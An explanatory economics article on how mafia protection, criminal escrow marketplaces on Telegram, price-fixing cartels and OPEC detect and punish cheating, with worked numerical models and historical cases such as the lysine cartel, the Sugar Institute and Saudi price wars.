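Suppose the visitor demands 100, the damage would be 2,000, and r is 50%. The shopkeeper pays if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the visitor is real. If heavier policing cuts r to 5%, he pays only if he is certain the visitor is real.

*The Extortion Relationship* (2016) describes how shopkeepers respond to demands for money from mafiosi and from fakers who pose as them. Where policing is usually heavy, no shopkeeper pays and fakers don't bother to ask. Where policing is light and most of the people asking are real mafiosi, shopkeepers pay everyone who asks, including fakers, and there is no violence. Between these extremes, shopkeepers sometimes refuse, partly to find out whether they are dealing with a real mafioso. If they are, he attacks to protect his reputation. Frightened shopkeepers then start paying again, which attracts new fakers.

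Frequent violence is therefore a sign that a mafia's control is incomplete. Smith and Varese add that a change in policing, a succession dispute within the Mafia, or inflation can set off violence that lasts until people know what to expect again.

*The Extortion Relationship* also simulated 1,000 shopkeepers whose fear faded over time. A shopkeeper who had just been punished was certain that he would be punished again if he refused to pay. He then divided that probability by 1.1 at each step without punishment. With a demand of 100 and expected damage of 1,000,000, he would pay for about 97 steps, or a little over three months, before risking another refusal. When each punishment cost the mafia the value of ten payments, it could not afford to keep punishing, and everyone stopped paying. The mafia needed far less violence when shopkeepers also learned from what happened to their neighbours.

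In both models, the shopkeeper pays only for safety from the man who collects the money. The models help explain how a mafioso collects his fee, but not why he would then enforce other people's deals.

### What keeps the enforcer honest

The coachman could not sue the guarantor any more than he could sue the seller. Suppose the guarantor earns 10 a week in tips, and a dishonest seller offers him 40 to let a lame horse through. If buyers would find out and stop using him, he refuses as long as the tips he would lose are worth more than the bribe. With a weekly discount factor δ, that means

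10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 40,

so δ must be at least 0.8. A mafioso who is settled in his town easily meets this condition, though one who expects to be arrested within days may not.

But this calculation gives the mafioso a reason to protect only customers whose opinion matters to him. The same coachman once owned a blind horse, and his protector helped him sell it as a good one. Gambetta suggests the buyer may have been a stranger whose future business was worth little. The sale may also have been advertising, because it showed everyone in the market what happened to people without a protector. Gambetta writes that a mafioso has an interest in "regulated injections of distrust", since he would be out of work if people could trust each other without him.

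Competition does little to restrain the enforcer either. According to Bandiera, rival mafia groups in Sicily fought over territory instead of cutting their prices, so a landowner dealt with one group at a time. *From Wild West to the Godfather* (Anderson and Bandiera, 2001) models a mafia as a coalition of local enforcers that controls how many members it has but lets them set their own prices, so they have little reason to leave. In the model, the coalition keeps spare members to deter new rivals, but customers can still guard their own property, which limits how much an enforcer can charge.

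Many customers had little power to keep the guarantor honest because they had nowhere else to go. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who studied Sicily in the 1870s, wrote that a man who turned to the law ran a high risk of being shot. If only one in five of the guarantor's customers could leave after a betrayal, he would lose 2 a week instead of 10, and he would refuse the bribe only if δ were above 0.95.

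### Land, lemons and peasant revolts

Gambetta's theory implies that mafias should appear where people have property or deals that the state does not protect. Sicily began to abolish feudalism in 1812, and by 1860 the number of large landowners had grown from about 2,000 to 20,000. The island usually had fewer than 350 policemen for its countryside. Guards who had worked for the barons could now sell their services to many smaller owners.

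Bandiera argued that dividing the land also made owners willing to pay more, because thieves who avoid a protected farm go to the one next door. Suppose an area yields 100 a year and the mafia can save 80 of it from thieves. If two owners each have half the land and both have protection, each keeps 40 before paying for it. If only one has protection, the thieves take everything from his neighbour and he keeps all 50. Each would therefore pay 10 to have the other left out, so each has to offer 10 to avoid being left out himself, and the mafia collects 20.

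With more owners, more neighbours are bidding to leave any one man exposed:

| Owners | What the mafia collects if it can save 80 | What it collects if it can save 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 80 | 40 |

With five owners, a mafia that saves 90 earns half as much as one that saves 80, because owners are less anxious to push thieves onto their neighbours when there is less theft. In the model, a mafia therefore has a reason to tolerate some theft, or even to arrange it, much as Gambetta's guarantor gains from some cheating.

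Bandiera tested the link with land using an 1881 parliamentary survey of 70 towns in western Sicily. She took the strength of the mafia in each town from the chief prosecutor's answers and the size of landholdings from the mayor's. The mafia was active or very active in 28 of the 55 towns where small or medium holdings prevailed (51%), but in only 3 of the 15 with large estates (20%). On a scale from 0 to 3, mafia activity was about 0.7 points higher where land was divided, or 0.6 after allowing for vineyards, which were worth more than grain and needed more guarding.

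The pattern fits her theory, but land division alone accounted for only 6% of the variation between towns. She also had no measure of banditry or of how many landlords lived elsewhere. Large landowners may have been better at getting the government to send police, which would produce the same pattern even if neighbours never bid against each other.

*Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, by Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, uses local judges' answers to the same inquiry from 127 towns across the island. Growing oranges and lemons was the strongest predictor of mafia presence. Foreign demand for citrus was very high in the late 1800s, but few growers could enter the business because they needed suitable land, walls to keep out thieves and enough money to wait years for the trees to grow. Those who did made large profits and were obvious targets for thieves.

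Dimico and colleagues found that divided land also explained some of the variation, but they found some support for a link with large plantations, which fits poorly with Bandiera's account. Their sample is better because it includes eastern Sicily. They also mention a parallel study that used police figures from 1900 and found a strong link with sulphur mining, so citrus may matter mainly as an example of something valuable that the police did not guard.

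In *Weak States* (2020), Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca studied how the Mafia spread later. A severe drought in 1893 helped the Fasci, a socialist peasant movement, to grow, and landowners and local politicians turned to the Mafia to resist it. The economists used differences in rainfall between towns to estimate how much the movement contributed to the Mafia's presence in 1900. Neither landowners nor mafiosi could control the rainfall, but drought may also have driven hungry people to steal, which would have raised the demand for guards regardless of the Fasci. Using thugs to break a strike is also a different service from paying someone to guarantee a sale.

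The three studies show where the Mafia was strong, but they don't measure how often mafiosi guaranteed deals. It could have been strong among lemon groves because it guarded them or because it preyed on them. Around 1872, a Dr Galati complained that "men of honour" were using violence to force him to sell his lemon grove outside Palermo.

### Protection or extortion

Some scholars think that calling the Mafia an industry misses much of what it does. Reuter and Paoli (2020), in *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?*, compared the Sicilian and American Cosa Nostras, the 'Ndrangheta, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. Members join for life, treat each other as kin and in principle must obey any order. Of the groups' many activities, the most distinctive historically was gaining and using power. Maximizing profit is still not their main aim, except perhaps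 in the American case.

Reuter and Paoli agree that mafias settle disputes and provide security, so they can accept the coachman's story. But the disagreement affects how far a customer should trust a mafioso. A firm that sells protection will look after a customer who pays well for years, while a boss who wants to control the town may sacrifice that customer to please a politician.

A good way to tell a service from extortion is to see what happens when the mafioso goes to prison. If he was really protecting his customers, they should be cheated more and look for a replacement. If he was only extorting money, they will be glad to see him go. By this test, the coachman had been buying a service. The two also differ in how they treat people who refuse to pay. A genuine guarantor leaves them unprotected, while an extorter harms them, for example by burning down their shops. Lastly, a fee for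 guaranteeing sales should rise with the value of the sales, while an extorter charges whatever the victim will pay to avoid harm.

Real cases are rarely so clear. Franchetti thought that where criminals dominated most dealings, avoiding harm could not be separated from gaining a benefit, because a payment that bought off a mafioso's hostility could also win his help against competitors. In Anderson and Bandiera's model, a mafia with a monopoly profits from robbing people who have not bought protection, because the robberies bring in customers. Willing payment is also weak evidence that the service is useful. In Bandiera's model, each landowner is better off buying protection whatever his neighbours do, yet all of them might have been better off if nobody had bought it.

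Gambetta's theory explains why people sometimes sought out mafiosi and missed them when they were gone, which extortion alone cannot explain. It is less convincing as a description of everything mafias do, and its best support comes from anecdotes about particular trades.

### Online guarantee markets

Since about 2021, a large criminal trade has grown around guarantors who hold money instead of threatening violence. Chinese-language "guarantee" marketplaces on the messaging app Telegram host merchants who sell stolen data, money-laundering services and tools for fraud. According to the security company Flare, the marketplace operator holds each payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery, and decides any disputes.

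Merchants also leave a deposit, which the operator can use to compensate cheated customers, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Payments are in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Because the operator already has the money, he does not need to find or frighten a dishonest merchant. He earns transaction fees and charges merchants for advertising.

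Users still have to trust the operator not to keep their deposits. Xinbi Guarantee has processed at least $24 billion since opening in 2022, or very roughly $6 billion a year. Assuming a 0.5% fee, it would earn about $30 million a year, which gives it a good reason to stay honest as long as it expects to stay open. An operator that expects police to shut it down next month would be more tempted to disappear with the deposits.

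Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated the volumes for the three largest markets:

| Market | Estimated transactions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | Over $27 billion | Telegram removed its channels in May 2025 |
| Xinbi Guarantee | At least $24 billion | Telegram removed its channels in May 2025, but it recovered; Britain sanctioned it in March 2026 and the United States in September |
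| Tudou Guarantee | Over $12 billion | It stopped trading through its public Telegram groups in January 2026 |

Telegram banned Huione and Xinbi on 13 May 2025, twelve days after the US Treasury named Huione's parent group a primary money laundering concern, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. Huione had prepared by buying 30% of the marketplace Tudou in December 2024, and then directed its merchants there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*.

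Tudou's business declined soon afterwards. On 6 January 2026, Cambodian and Chinese authorities arrested Chen Zhi, head of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, whom prosecutors accuse of running a huge investment scam. The company denies wrongdoing. Activity in Tudou's main wallets dropped sharply within days of the arrest. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one.

Xinbi did better after Telegram banned it. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace Halts Telegram Transactions After Processing Over $12 Billion* (2026) put the combined total for Huione and Xinbi at over $35 billion, which would leave about $8 billion for Xinbi. If that total dates from around the time of the ban, Xinbi did most of its $24 billion of business after Telegram first removed it. Elliptic's founder said in January that Telegram was no longer acting against these markets.

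Merchants can change guarantors much more easily than a Sicilian landowner could. Tajin Group, a Chinese-speaking crew that sells phishing and money laundering services, worked on a market called Dabai from May 2025 to April 2026 and then moved to Xinbi. The markets let a merchant use only one of them at a time, and Tajin stopped trading on Dabai before it opened on Xinbi, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). This freedom to leave gives operators a reason to treat merchants fairly. But Tajin has bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames, and a merchant who can easily change his name has less of a reputation to lose, which makes the deposit more important.

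Holding the money also gives the authorities something to seize. On 9 September 2026, the United States announced sanctions on Xinbi and the seizure of $52.8 million from 52 connected wallets (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). Xinbi's main Telegram channel was unavailable that day. The sum is only about 0.2% of everything Xinbi had processed, but most of that money had already gone to merchants. If the wallets held deposits, merchants who had never cheated a customer lost theirs too.

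## How price-fixing firms detect and punish cheating

Firms that fix prices have to enforce the agreement themselves, without a mafioso or escrow operator. They use sales figures to work out who is cheating, then punish the cheater by cutting prices or demanding compensation.

Firms in a cartel usually cheat by offering secret discounts. In a hypothetical example, five firms agree to charge 95 cents a pound for a food additive that would sell for 70 cents if they competed. One of them quietly offers a large customer 90 cents, takes the order from a competitor and still earns most of the cartel's profit on it. If it announced the lower price, the others would match it and it would gain little. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) therefore treats policing a cartel as a problem of information. A cartel that detects discounts slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so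 that its members have little to gain from cheating.

### Secret discounts and lost customers

A firm can hide one discount more easily than a hundred. If a competitor has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one out of 100 and is almost certain to hear about at least one out of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price with small shops and to cheat with large buyers. He cited a government study of American steel prices in 1939, in which very large buyers got bigger discounts than small ones. One very large buyer refused to reveal what it had paid, to protect its suppliers.

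Unlike most large buyers, governments often open sealed bids in public, so every competitor sees who undercut the agreed price. Private customers' reports of low prices are less reliable, since a customer may invent a rival's offer to get a discount. A pricing algorithm can monitor posted prices constantly, but it would not detect a private rebate.

Firms therefore have to infer cheating from the customers they lose, though some customers leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20. That would happen in about 8% of fair games, so he might keep playing. The same rate of losses would occur in only about 2% of fair games with 100 rounds, and in almost none with 1,000. Similarly, a firm needs many sales before it can be confident that a competitor is cheating.

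Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its competitors had good reason to suspect it. With ten firms and 100 buyers, each 90% likely to stay with its usual supplier, a cheat could increase its sales by about 5% at the expense of any one competitor, or by about 50% if it took a little from all nine. If the nine compared their losses, the limit would fall to about 29%. More sellers therefore make cheating more tempting, and so do new or disloyal buyers, whose movements help to hide it. Comparing losses helps less if one of the firms supplying the figures is the cheat.

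His evidence for the theory was weak. Across 17 industries, profits seemed to rise with concentration only where the four largest firms sold more than about 80% of the output. He admitted that this pattern would support any theory in which more firms mean more competition.

### Price wars when nobody has cheated

Stigler said much more about detecting cheating than about punishing it. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Green and Porter asked how firms should punish cheating when they can never be sure it happened. In their model, firms sell an identical product and see only its market price and their own output. The price falls when a competitor produces too much, but also when customers buy less. Oil producers face the same ambiguity when the price of crude drops.

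The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then go back to cooperating. To see how long this price war must last, suppose that

- each firm earns 10 in a month of cooperation and 4 in a month of price war;
- a firm that cheats earns an extra 6 in that month;
- a low price appears in 10% of honest months and in 60% of months when a firm cheats;
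- the discount factor is 0.99.

Let V be the value of a firm's present and future profits at the start of a cooperative month, and W their value at the start of a price war. If wars last three months and nobody cheats,

V = 10 + 0.99 × (0.9V + 0.1W)

W = 4 + (4 × 0.99) + (4 × 0.99²) + 0.99³V.

Solving these gives V ≈ 863.7 and W ≈ 849.9, so a price war costs each firm about 13.8. Cheating makes a war 50 percentage points more likely the next month, so its expected cost is 0.99 × 0.5 × 13.8, or about 6.8. This is more than the 6 a firm would gain by cheating, so it keeps to the agreement. If a war lasted two months, it would cost each firm only about 10. The expected cost of cheating would then be 4.9, less than the gain, and every firm would cheat.

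The cartel pays for this deterrent even if all its members are honest. On average it has ten cooperative months and then a three-month war, so each firm earns (10 × 10 + 3 × 4)/13, or about 8.6 a month instead of 10. Longer wars deter more strongly but waste more profit (the averages below allow for discounting):

| Length of price war | Expected cost of cheating once | Enough to deter a gain of 6? | Average monthly profit if nobody cheats |
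|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.7 | No | 9.5 |
| 2 months | 4.9 | No | 9.0 |
| 3 months | 6.8 | Yes | 8.6 |
| 6 months | 11.0 | Yes | 7.8 |
| 12 months | 15.9 | Yes | 6.8 |
| Permanent | 27.2 | Yes | 4.6 |

The last row shows the punishment from the first section, where the two drug sellers stopped cooperating for good after one betrayal. That threat had no downside for them because they could not mistake bad luck for cheating. The firms here can make that mistake, and a false alarm would end the cartel after an average of ten months.

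The firms in this model know that nobody has cheated, because they all understand that cheating is unprofitable. They fight the price war anyway, because ignoring low prices would make cheating profitable. Once the war has begun, no firm can gain by raising its price alone. If the firms could all meet, they would want to end the war, but a firm that expected this would have less reason to keep to the agreement in the first place.

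With better information, firms could deter cheating with shorter price wars. If a low price appeared in only 2% of months when no firm cheated, a two-month war would be enough, and average profit would rise to about 9.8.

In Green and Porter's model, prices collapse repeatedly even when a cartel is working well, so competition authorities cannot treat the collapses as a sign that collusion is failing. Economists had usually read them that way, and some argued that the authorities had no need to step in. Green and Porter's argument applies best to stable industries where firms sell identical goods and cannot punish one member without hurting the rest.

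### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. Railroads had formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, and Porter (1983) analysed its weekly records from 1880 to 1886 in *A Study of Cartel Stability*. Based on these data, he rejected the explanation that prices moved only because demand and costs changed, in favour of one in which the railroads also switched between cooperating and competing. His estimates implied roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks.

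The switching shows that price wars occurred, but not what started them. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, accounted for commodity market conditions and the rates of other forms of transport. They found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets set off the unstable periods, while ordinary cycles in demand did not. This fits the theory fairly well, because a railroad that loses traffic unexpectedly can easily suspect a competitor of cheating. But a shock could also have led a railroad to actually cut its rates, which would look much the same in the data.

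In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion*, Levenstein tested theories of this kind using documents and prices from a cartel of bromine makers, covering 1885 to 1914. She found that the firms' patience, what they could observe and how well they could design punishments all affected their success.

### Sales reports and forced purchases

Many cartels that authorities later uncovered had tried to get better information than a market price. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) uses European Commission decisions to describe several. These cartels sold mainly to industrial customers, who negotiated prices privately, so members could not see what their competitors charged or sold.

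Five firms that dominated the market for lysine, an additive that helps pigs and poultry grow, ran a cartel until mid-1995. Ajinomoto and Sewon wanted to give each firm its own territory, but Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) persuaded the group to set sales quotas. For 1992, these ranged from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 for Ajinomoto. Every month the firms reported their sales to Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto executive, who compiled the figures in a "scorecard" for the quarterly meetings. A firm that exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had fallen short of theirs.

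ADM also belonged to the citric acid cartel, which operated from 1991 to 1995 and used much the same system. Its five members based their market shares on sales over the previous three years. They reported monthly figures to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, and independent Swiss auditors checked them. In November 1991, the members required Haarmann and Reimer to buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it seems to have done so. In the vitamins cartel, firms met quarterly to compare their sales with their quotas, and those that had sold too much compensated the others.

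Cartel members did not always report honestly. Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the other lysine producers misleading figures. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, equal to nearly 5% of its 1992 quota, even though its own executive kept the scorecards. Harrington and Skrzypacz still judge the lysine agreement largely successful. In the citric acid cartel, each producer kept very close to its planned output. The Commission later compared the figures reported in a carbonless paper cartel with real sales and found them accurate.

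### Why compensation costs less than a price war

In a price war, every member loses profit and customers get lower prices. If the figures in the monthly example apply to five firms, a three-month war costs them 5 × 3 × 6, or 90 in total. If the firm that sold too much instead paid the other members 7, the payment would outweigh a cheat's gain of 6 without hurting the others or reducing the group's total profit. A firm that exceeded its quota by luck would also have to pay, but it could expect compensation when its luck changed.

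Compensation can also remove the reason to undercut. Suppose the additive costs 60 cents a pound to make, and for every pound a firm sells, it pays each of the other four firms 5 cents. A firm that takes a sale from a competitor pays out 20 cents and misses the 5 cents it would have received, so the extra pound costs it 85 cents instead of 60. If competing firms add 10 cents to their costs, as they did when the price was 70, they will now charge 95, and none will gain by charging less. When sales are equal, the payments cancel out, and each firm keeps a profit of 35 cents a pound instead of 10.

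If each of n firms pays z for every unit it sells, taking a sale from a competitor costs a firm an extra z × n/(n − 1).

Harrington and Skrzypacz found that getting firms to report honestly is the harder task, since each pound of product a firm hides saves it 20 cents. Auditors can ask for invoices, but a firm can leave some out, and nobody can prove that it made no other sales. In their model, the cartel is therefore more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. Hiding sales raises that risk, so a firm reports truthfully if it values the cartel's future enough. Demand may also be low by chance, so some risk of collapse remains even if every firm is honest.

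This works only if demand is fairly predictable. In a simple version of the model with n firms, where all levels of demand between a minimum and a maximum are equally likely, the maximum must be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum. That limit is three times the minimum for three firms and about 1.7 times for five. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is realistic because makers of such basic products can usually foresee most changes in demand. But they found little evidence that cartel members had discussed what would make the agreement collapse, so that part of the explanation is an assumption.

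Forced purchases also attracted little attention, because firms in these industries often bought from each other anyway.

More information does not always help a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, point to several cartels that worked to keep members' sales private. They show that such secrecy can raise profits when each firm acts as a monopolist in its home market and stays out of the others. One possible reason is that a firm that knows when demand is high in another firm's market knows the best time to enter it.

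### Mild punishments in the Sugar Institute

Cartel members can also ask a suspected cheat what happened. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied the Sugar Institute, formed in December 1927 by 14 firms that owned nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States. Louis Placé, a vice president of the refiner McCahan, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings from January 1929 to mid-1930. Only about six McCahan executives saw the notes, which are candid enough to show that the president of another company committed perjury.

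Members of the Sugar Institute agreed explicitly on almost every term of sale except price. The Institute did not set prices or market shares, and refiners colluded on price tacitly, each relying on how it expected the others to react. They already announced their prices publicly and usually matched each other's cuts within minutes, so a refiner could win customers only with a hidden discount, such as selling good sugar as "damaged" or giving a customer extra time to pay. The Institute banned quantity discounts, fixed the grace period for payment and made refiners report every sale of damaged sugar.

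These rules cost the refiners money. When large buyers in Buffalo asked to receive sugar by barge and offered to pay the higher railroad rate, the Institute refused, because barge shipments could hide a discount.

At weekly meetings, refiners could accuse each other and reply. In March 1929, a refiner called American accused another, Federal, of secretly cutting its prices by loading barges free of charge. Federal answered that its contracts said "free on board", which it took to include loading. If American had started a price war straight away, it might have punished Federal over a misunderstanding. The other refiners, not knowing why American had cut its prices, might also have thought American was cheating.

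Refiners also cheated deliberately. One overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for certain customers. When an investigator uncovered such a case, the refiner usually explained itself or blamed its broker, then stopped, and the others took no further action. If it continued, the others tended to copy the practice. When one refiner charged the cheaper barge rate for rail shipments, for example, the others lowered their rail rates to match but did not start a general price war. They threatened to suspend all the rules only in parts of the South, where cheating was widespread.

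The sugar refiners punished cheating with more restraint than Green and Porter's model would suggest. Unlike the firms in that model, the refiners could investigate and often find out what had happened, and matching a rival's concession removed much of its advantage. Genesove and Mullin also attribute some of the restraint to the refiners' contracts with their sales agents.

The Institute raised refiners' profits even though its enforcement was mild. The margin between the refiners' price and their variable costs rose by about 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, more than doubling as a share of the price. Sellers outside the agreement also benefited. Imported refined sugar rose from under 0.5% of American consumption to almost 15% in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

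Unlike most modern cartels, the Institute also had the advantage of operating openly. Firms that have to hide their meetings would find it much harder to hold a hearing every week. The Department of Justice had reviewed the Institute's original code, though it later prosecuted the refiners, and the Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's practices in 1936.

### How long cartels last

Most estimates of the average cartel's lifespan fall between about five and eight years, according to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. Zhou notes in *Evaluating Leniency* that the international cartels that the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow studied lasted an average of eight years before breaking up.

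In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow separated cartels that competition authorities ended from those that ended "naturally", through cheating, disagreement or new competitors. Cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when the authorities began to pursue international cases more vigorously. Changes in how heavily individual firms discounted the future also affected how long their cartels lasted, which fits the first section's account of the discount factor.

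Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse on their own, without being broken up by antitrust authorities. This seems to contradict Green and Porter's model, in which healthy cartels regularly have price wars. But cartels that are already failing have more cheating to punish, so retaliation may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. These data also miss the most effective threats, which deter cheating and so are never carried out.

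All of these figures come from discovered cartels. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most estimates put the share of cartels uncovered since the Second World War at only 10% to 33%. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) uses a newer and much larger sample but has the same limitation, since its more than 500 cartels were all prosecuted by the US Department of Justice between 1961 and 2013.

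Discovery distorts the average duration of caught cartels in two opposite ways, because long-lived cartels are more likely to be caught but getting caught cuts them short. Suppose half of all cartels would last two years if left alone and the other half ten, and the authorities have a 5% chance of catching each cartel in any year it operates. They catch about 10% of the short-lived cartels and 40% of the long-lived ones, so about 80% of the caught cartels are from the long-lived group. Counting part of a year as a whole one, the caught cartels last 4.4 years on average, compared with 5.0 for all cartels. With other figures, the caught cartels could instead last longer on average than the rest.

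The evidence on how cartels detect cheating may be skewed toward methods that leave documents. Investigators can find monthly sales reports and records of auditors' checks, and a leniency programme gives members a reason to hand them over. Cartels that divided up territories, or relied on each firm to notice its own lost customers, would leave less evidence. Stigler suspected that the record also exaggerates cheating, because a conspiracy that avoids serious price-cutting is less likely to come to light.

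## Quota cheating and price wars in OPEC

OPEC's members can detect cheating more easily than price-fixing firms can, because their quotas are public and outside companies estimate how much each country pumps. But they lack a good way to punish a government that pumps too much.

### Setting quotas and measuring output

Five oil exporters founded OPEC in 1960, but it assigned no formal quotas until 1982. The political scientist Colgan (2014) notes in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that OPEC decides by consensus, so every member has a veto. Since late 2016, OPEC has also agreed output levels with Russia and other exporters in a wider group called OPEC+.

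Each country's quota starts from a baseline, a production figure that the members negotiate. When all members cut by the same percentage, a country with a higher baseline keeps a higher quota, as Libnanews explains in *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*. OPEC+ has hired consultants to assess how much each country can sustainably produce, and plans to use their findings for the 2027 baselines.

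Iraq wants the consultants to recognise a capacity of about 6 million barrels a day instead of a provisional 4.9 million, according to UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment* (2026). If the recognised capacity became Iraq's baseline and every member then cut by 10%, Iraq's quota would be 5.4 million barrels a day with the higher figure and 4.41 million with the lower one. Iraq could therefore gain almost a million barrels a day without cheating, by persuading the consultants to accept its figure. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, puts Iraq's capacity at 4.87 million.

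OPEC+ will use Iran's average output from August to October 2026, according to the energy price reporting service Argus Media. That rule rewards a country for pumping as much as it can in those three months, although Iran was at war at the time.

Members that overproduce have a reason to under-report, so OPEC averages monthly estimates from outside organizations, called secondary sources, according to the energy newsletter MEES. Argus Media listed eight of them in February 2025, including itself. Their estimates can differ a good deal. In March 2026, Kazakhstan pumped 350,000 barrels a day more than its target, according to Halabi, Itayim and Calik, who write for Argus. Trend's *Kazakhstan to increase oil output under new OPEC+ production plan* (2026) gives OPEC's own figure for the excess, which was about 160,000. Kazakhstan overproduced on either estimate, but the amount it should make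 up for is more than twice as large on Argus's.

*Competition in Global Oil Markets* (2014) describes OPEC's production deals as "legally unenforceable gentlemen's agreements". The OPEC+ monitoring committee can only make recommendations, and a country that breaks a deal can veto any penalty that requires unanimous consent. Expelling a country would free it to pump even more. According to MEES's *OPEC MEC Resolution*, OPEC set up a ministerial council at the end of 1984 to supervise discipline on production and prices, and promised complete internal transparency about members' oil sales. Saudi Arabia started a price war within about a year.

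### What a member gains by overproducing

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day at $70 each, and a member with a quota of 1.5 million pumps an extra 200,000. Take the combined short-run elasticity of supply and demand to be 0.2, so that when the price falls by 1%, higher consumption and lower output from other producers together absorb extra oil equal to 0.2% of the market. The extra 200,000 barrels are 0.2% of the market, so they lower the price by about 1%, or 70 cents.

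Ignoring production costs, the member gains about $14 million a day from the extra oil and loses about $1 million on the 1.5 million barrels it was already selling. A producer of 9 million barrels that keeps to its quota loses about $6 million. If the whole group sells 35 million barrels, it loses about $25 million a day on them, far more than the cheating member earns from the extra oil. Because that member still profits, OPEC faces the same commitment problem.

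The gain depends on the elasticity, which economists find hard to estimate:

| Combined elasticity | Fall in price | Net daily gain if a 1.5-million producer adds 200,000 | Net daily gain if a 9-million producer adds 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.70 | $12.8 million | $7.6 million |
| 0.1 | $1.40 | $11.6 million | $1.1 million |
| 0.05 | $2.80 | $9.2 million | −$11.8 million |

Roughly, a producer gains from pumping more as long as its share of the world market is smaller than the elasticity. A small member therefore nearly always gains. A very large one has a reason to hold back even without an agreement, but only if the elasticity is low. Including a production cost of $10 a barrel would lower every figure by $2 million.

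If ten small members each add 200,000 barrels a day and the elasticity is 0.2, the price falls by about 10%. Each small member gains only about $2 million a day, while the producer pumping 9 million barrels a day loses $63 million. The largest producer, which in OPEC is Saudi Arabia, therefore has the strongest reason to punish cheating.

### Three Saudi price wars

In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its output to support the oil price while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas and producers outside OPEC, such as those in the North Sea, expanded. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in mid-1985. Later that year, Saudi Arabia stopped defending the price and tried to regain market share. It offered refiners contracts that tied the price of its crude to what they earned from petrol and other products, so they could buy more without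 risking their margins.

The price of oil fell from about $30 a barrel in late 1985 to about $10 the next summer. Saudi Arabia pumped roughly 45% more oil in 1986 than in 1985, but the average price fell by almost half, so its revenue dropped by about a quarter. In December 1986, OPEC agreed on new quotas and a price of $18. By 1988, members were overproducing again and the price had slumped.

The 2014 price war had less to do with cheating. American shale producers, who had no agreement with OPEC to break, were taking a growing share of the market. Saudi Arabia feared that if OPEC cut output, shale producers would replace the lost supply. In November 2014, it persuaded the other members not to cut. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. Saudi Arabia ran a budget deficit of nearly $100 billion in 2015, and its foreign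 reserves had shrunk by about $200 billion by the end of 2016.

American output dipped and then recovered, so the price war did not remove the competition. In late 2016, OPEC agreed to cut 1.2 million barrels a day, and Russia and other exporters agreed to cut almost 600,000 more. The group kept to these cuts fairly well at first, partly because Saudi Arabia cut more than it had promised and partly because of the involuntary decline of Venezuela's oil industry.

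In March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, Russia refused to cut output further. Saudi Arabia discounted its oil and raised output to about 12 million barrels a day in April. Brent, which had been around $50 in early March, fell below $20. After about five weeks, OPEC+ agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, and members mostly complied. The price war may have persuaded Russia to return, but it is impossible to be sure, because the pandemic had caused demand to collapse and storage tanks were filling up, so exporters would soon have had to pump less anyway.

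Saudi Arabia chose when to start these price wars, and they had no set end, unlike the fixed-length ones in Green and Porter's model. They were also too expensive to use against one small cheat. Suppose a price war halves the price from $70 to $35 while Saudi Arabia raises its output from 9 million to 12 million barrels a day. Its revenue falls from $630 million a day to $420 million. The small member in the example cost Saudi Arabia only about $6 million a day, so a month of price war would cost as much as 33 months of tolerating that member. Against ten such members, a month of war would cost about as much as three months of their cheating. A member can therefore expect to go unpunished for overproducing as long as not too many others do the same.

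### Whether OPEC is a cartel

Members have overproduced so often that their quotas may never have restrained them much. Colgan found that nine main members, taken together, exceeded their quotas in 96% of months from 1982 to 2009, by 10% on average. From this and three other tests, he concluded that OPEC had little or no effect on how much its members pumped.

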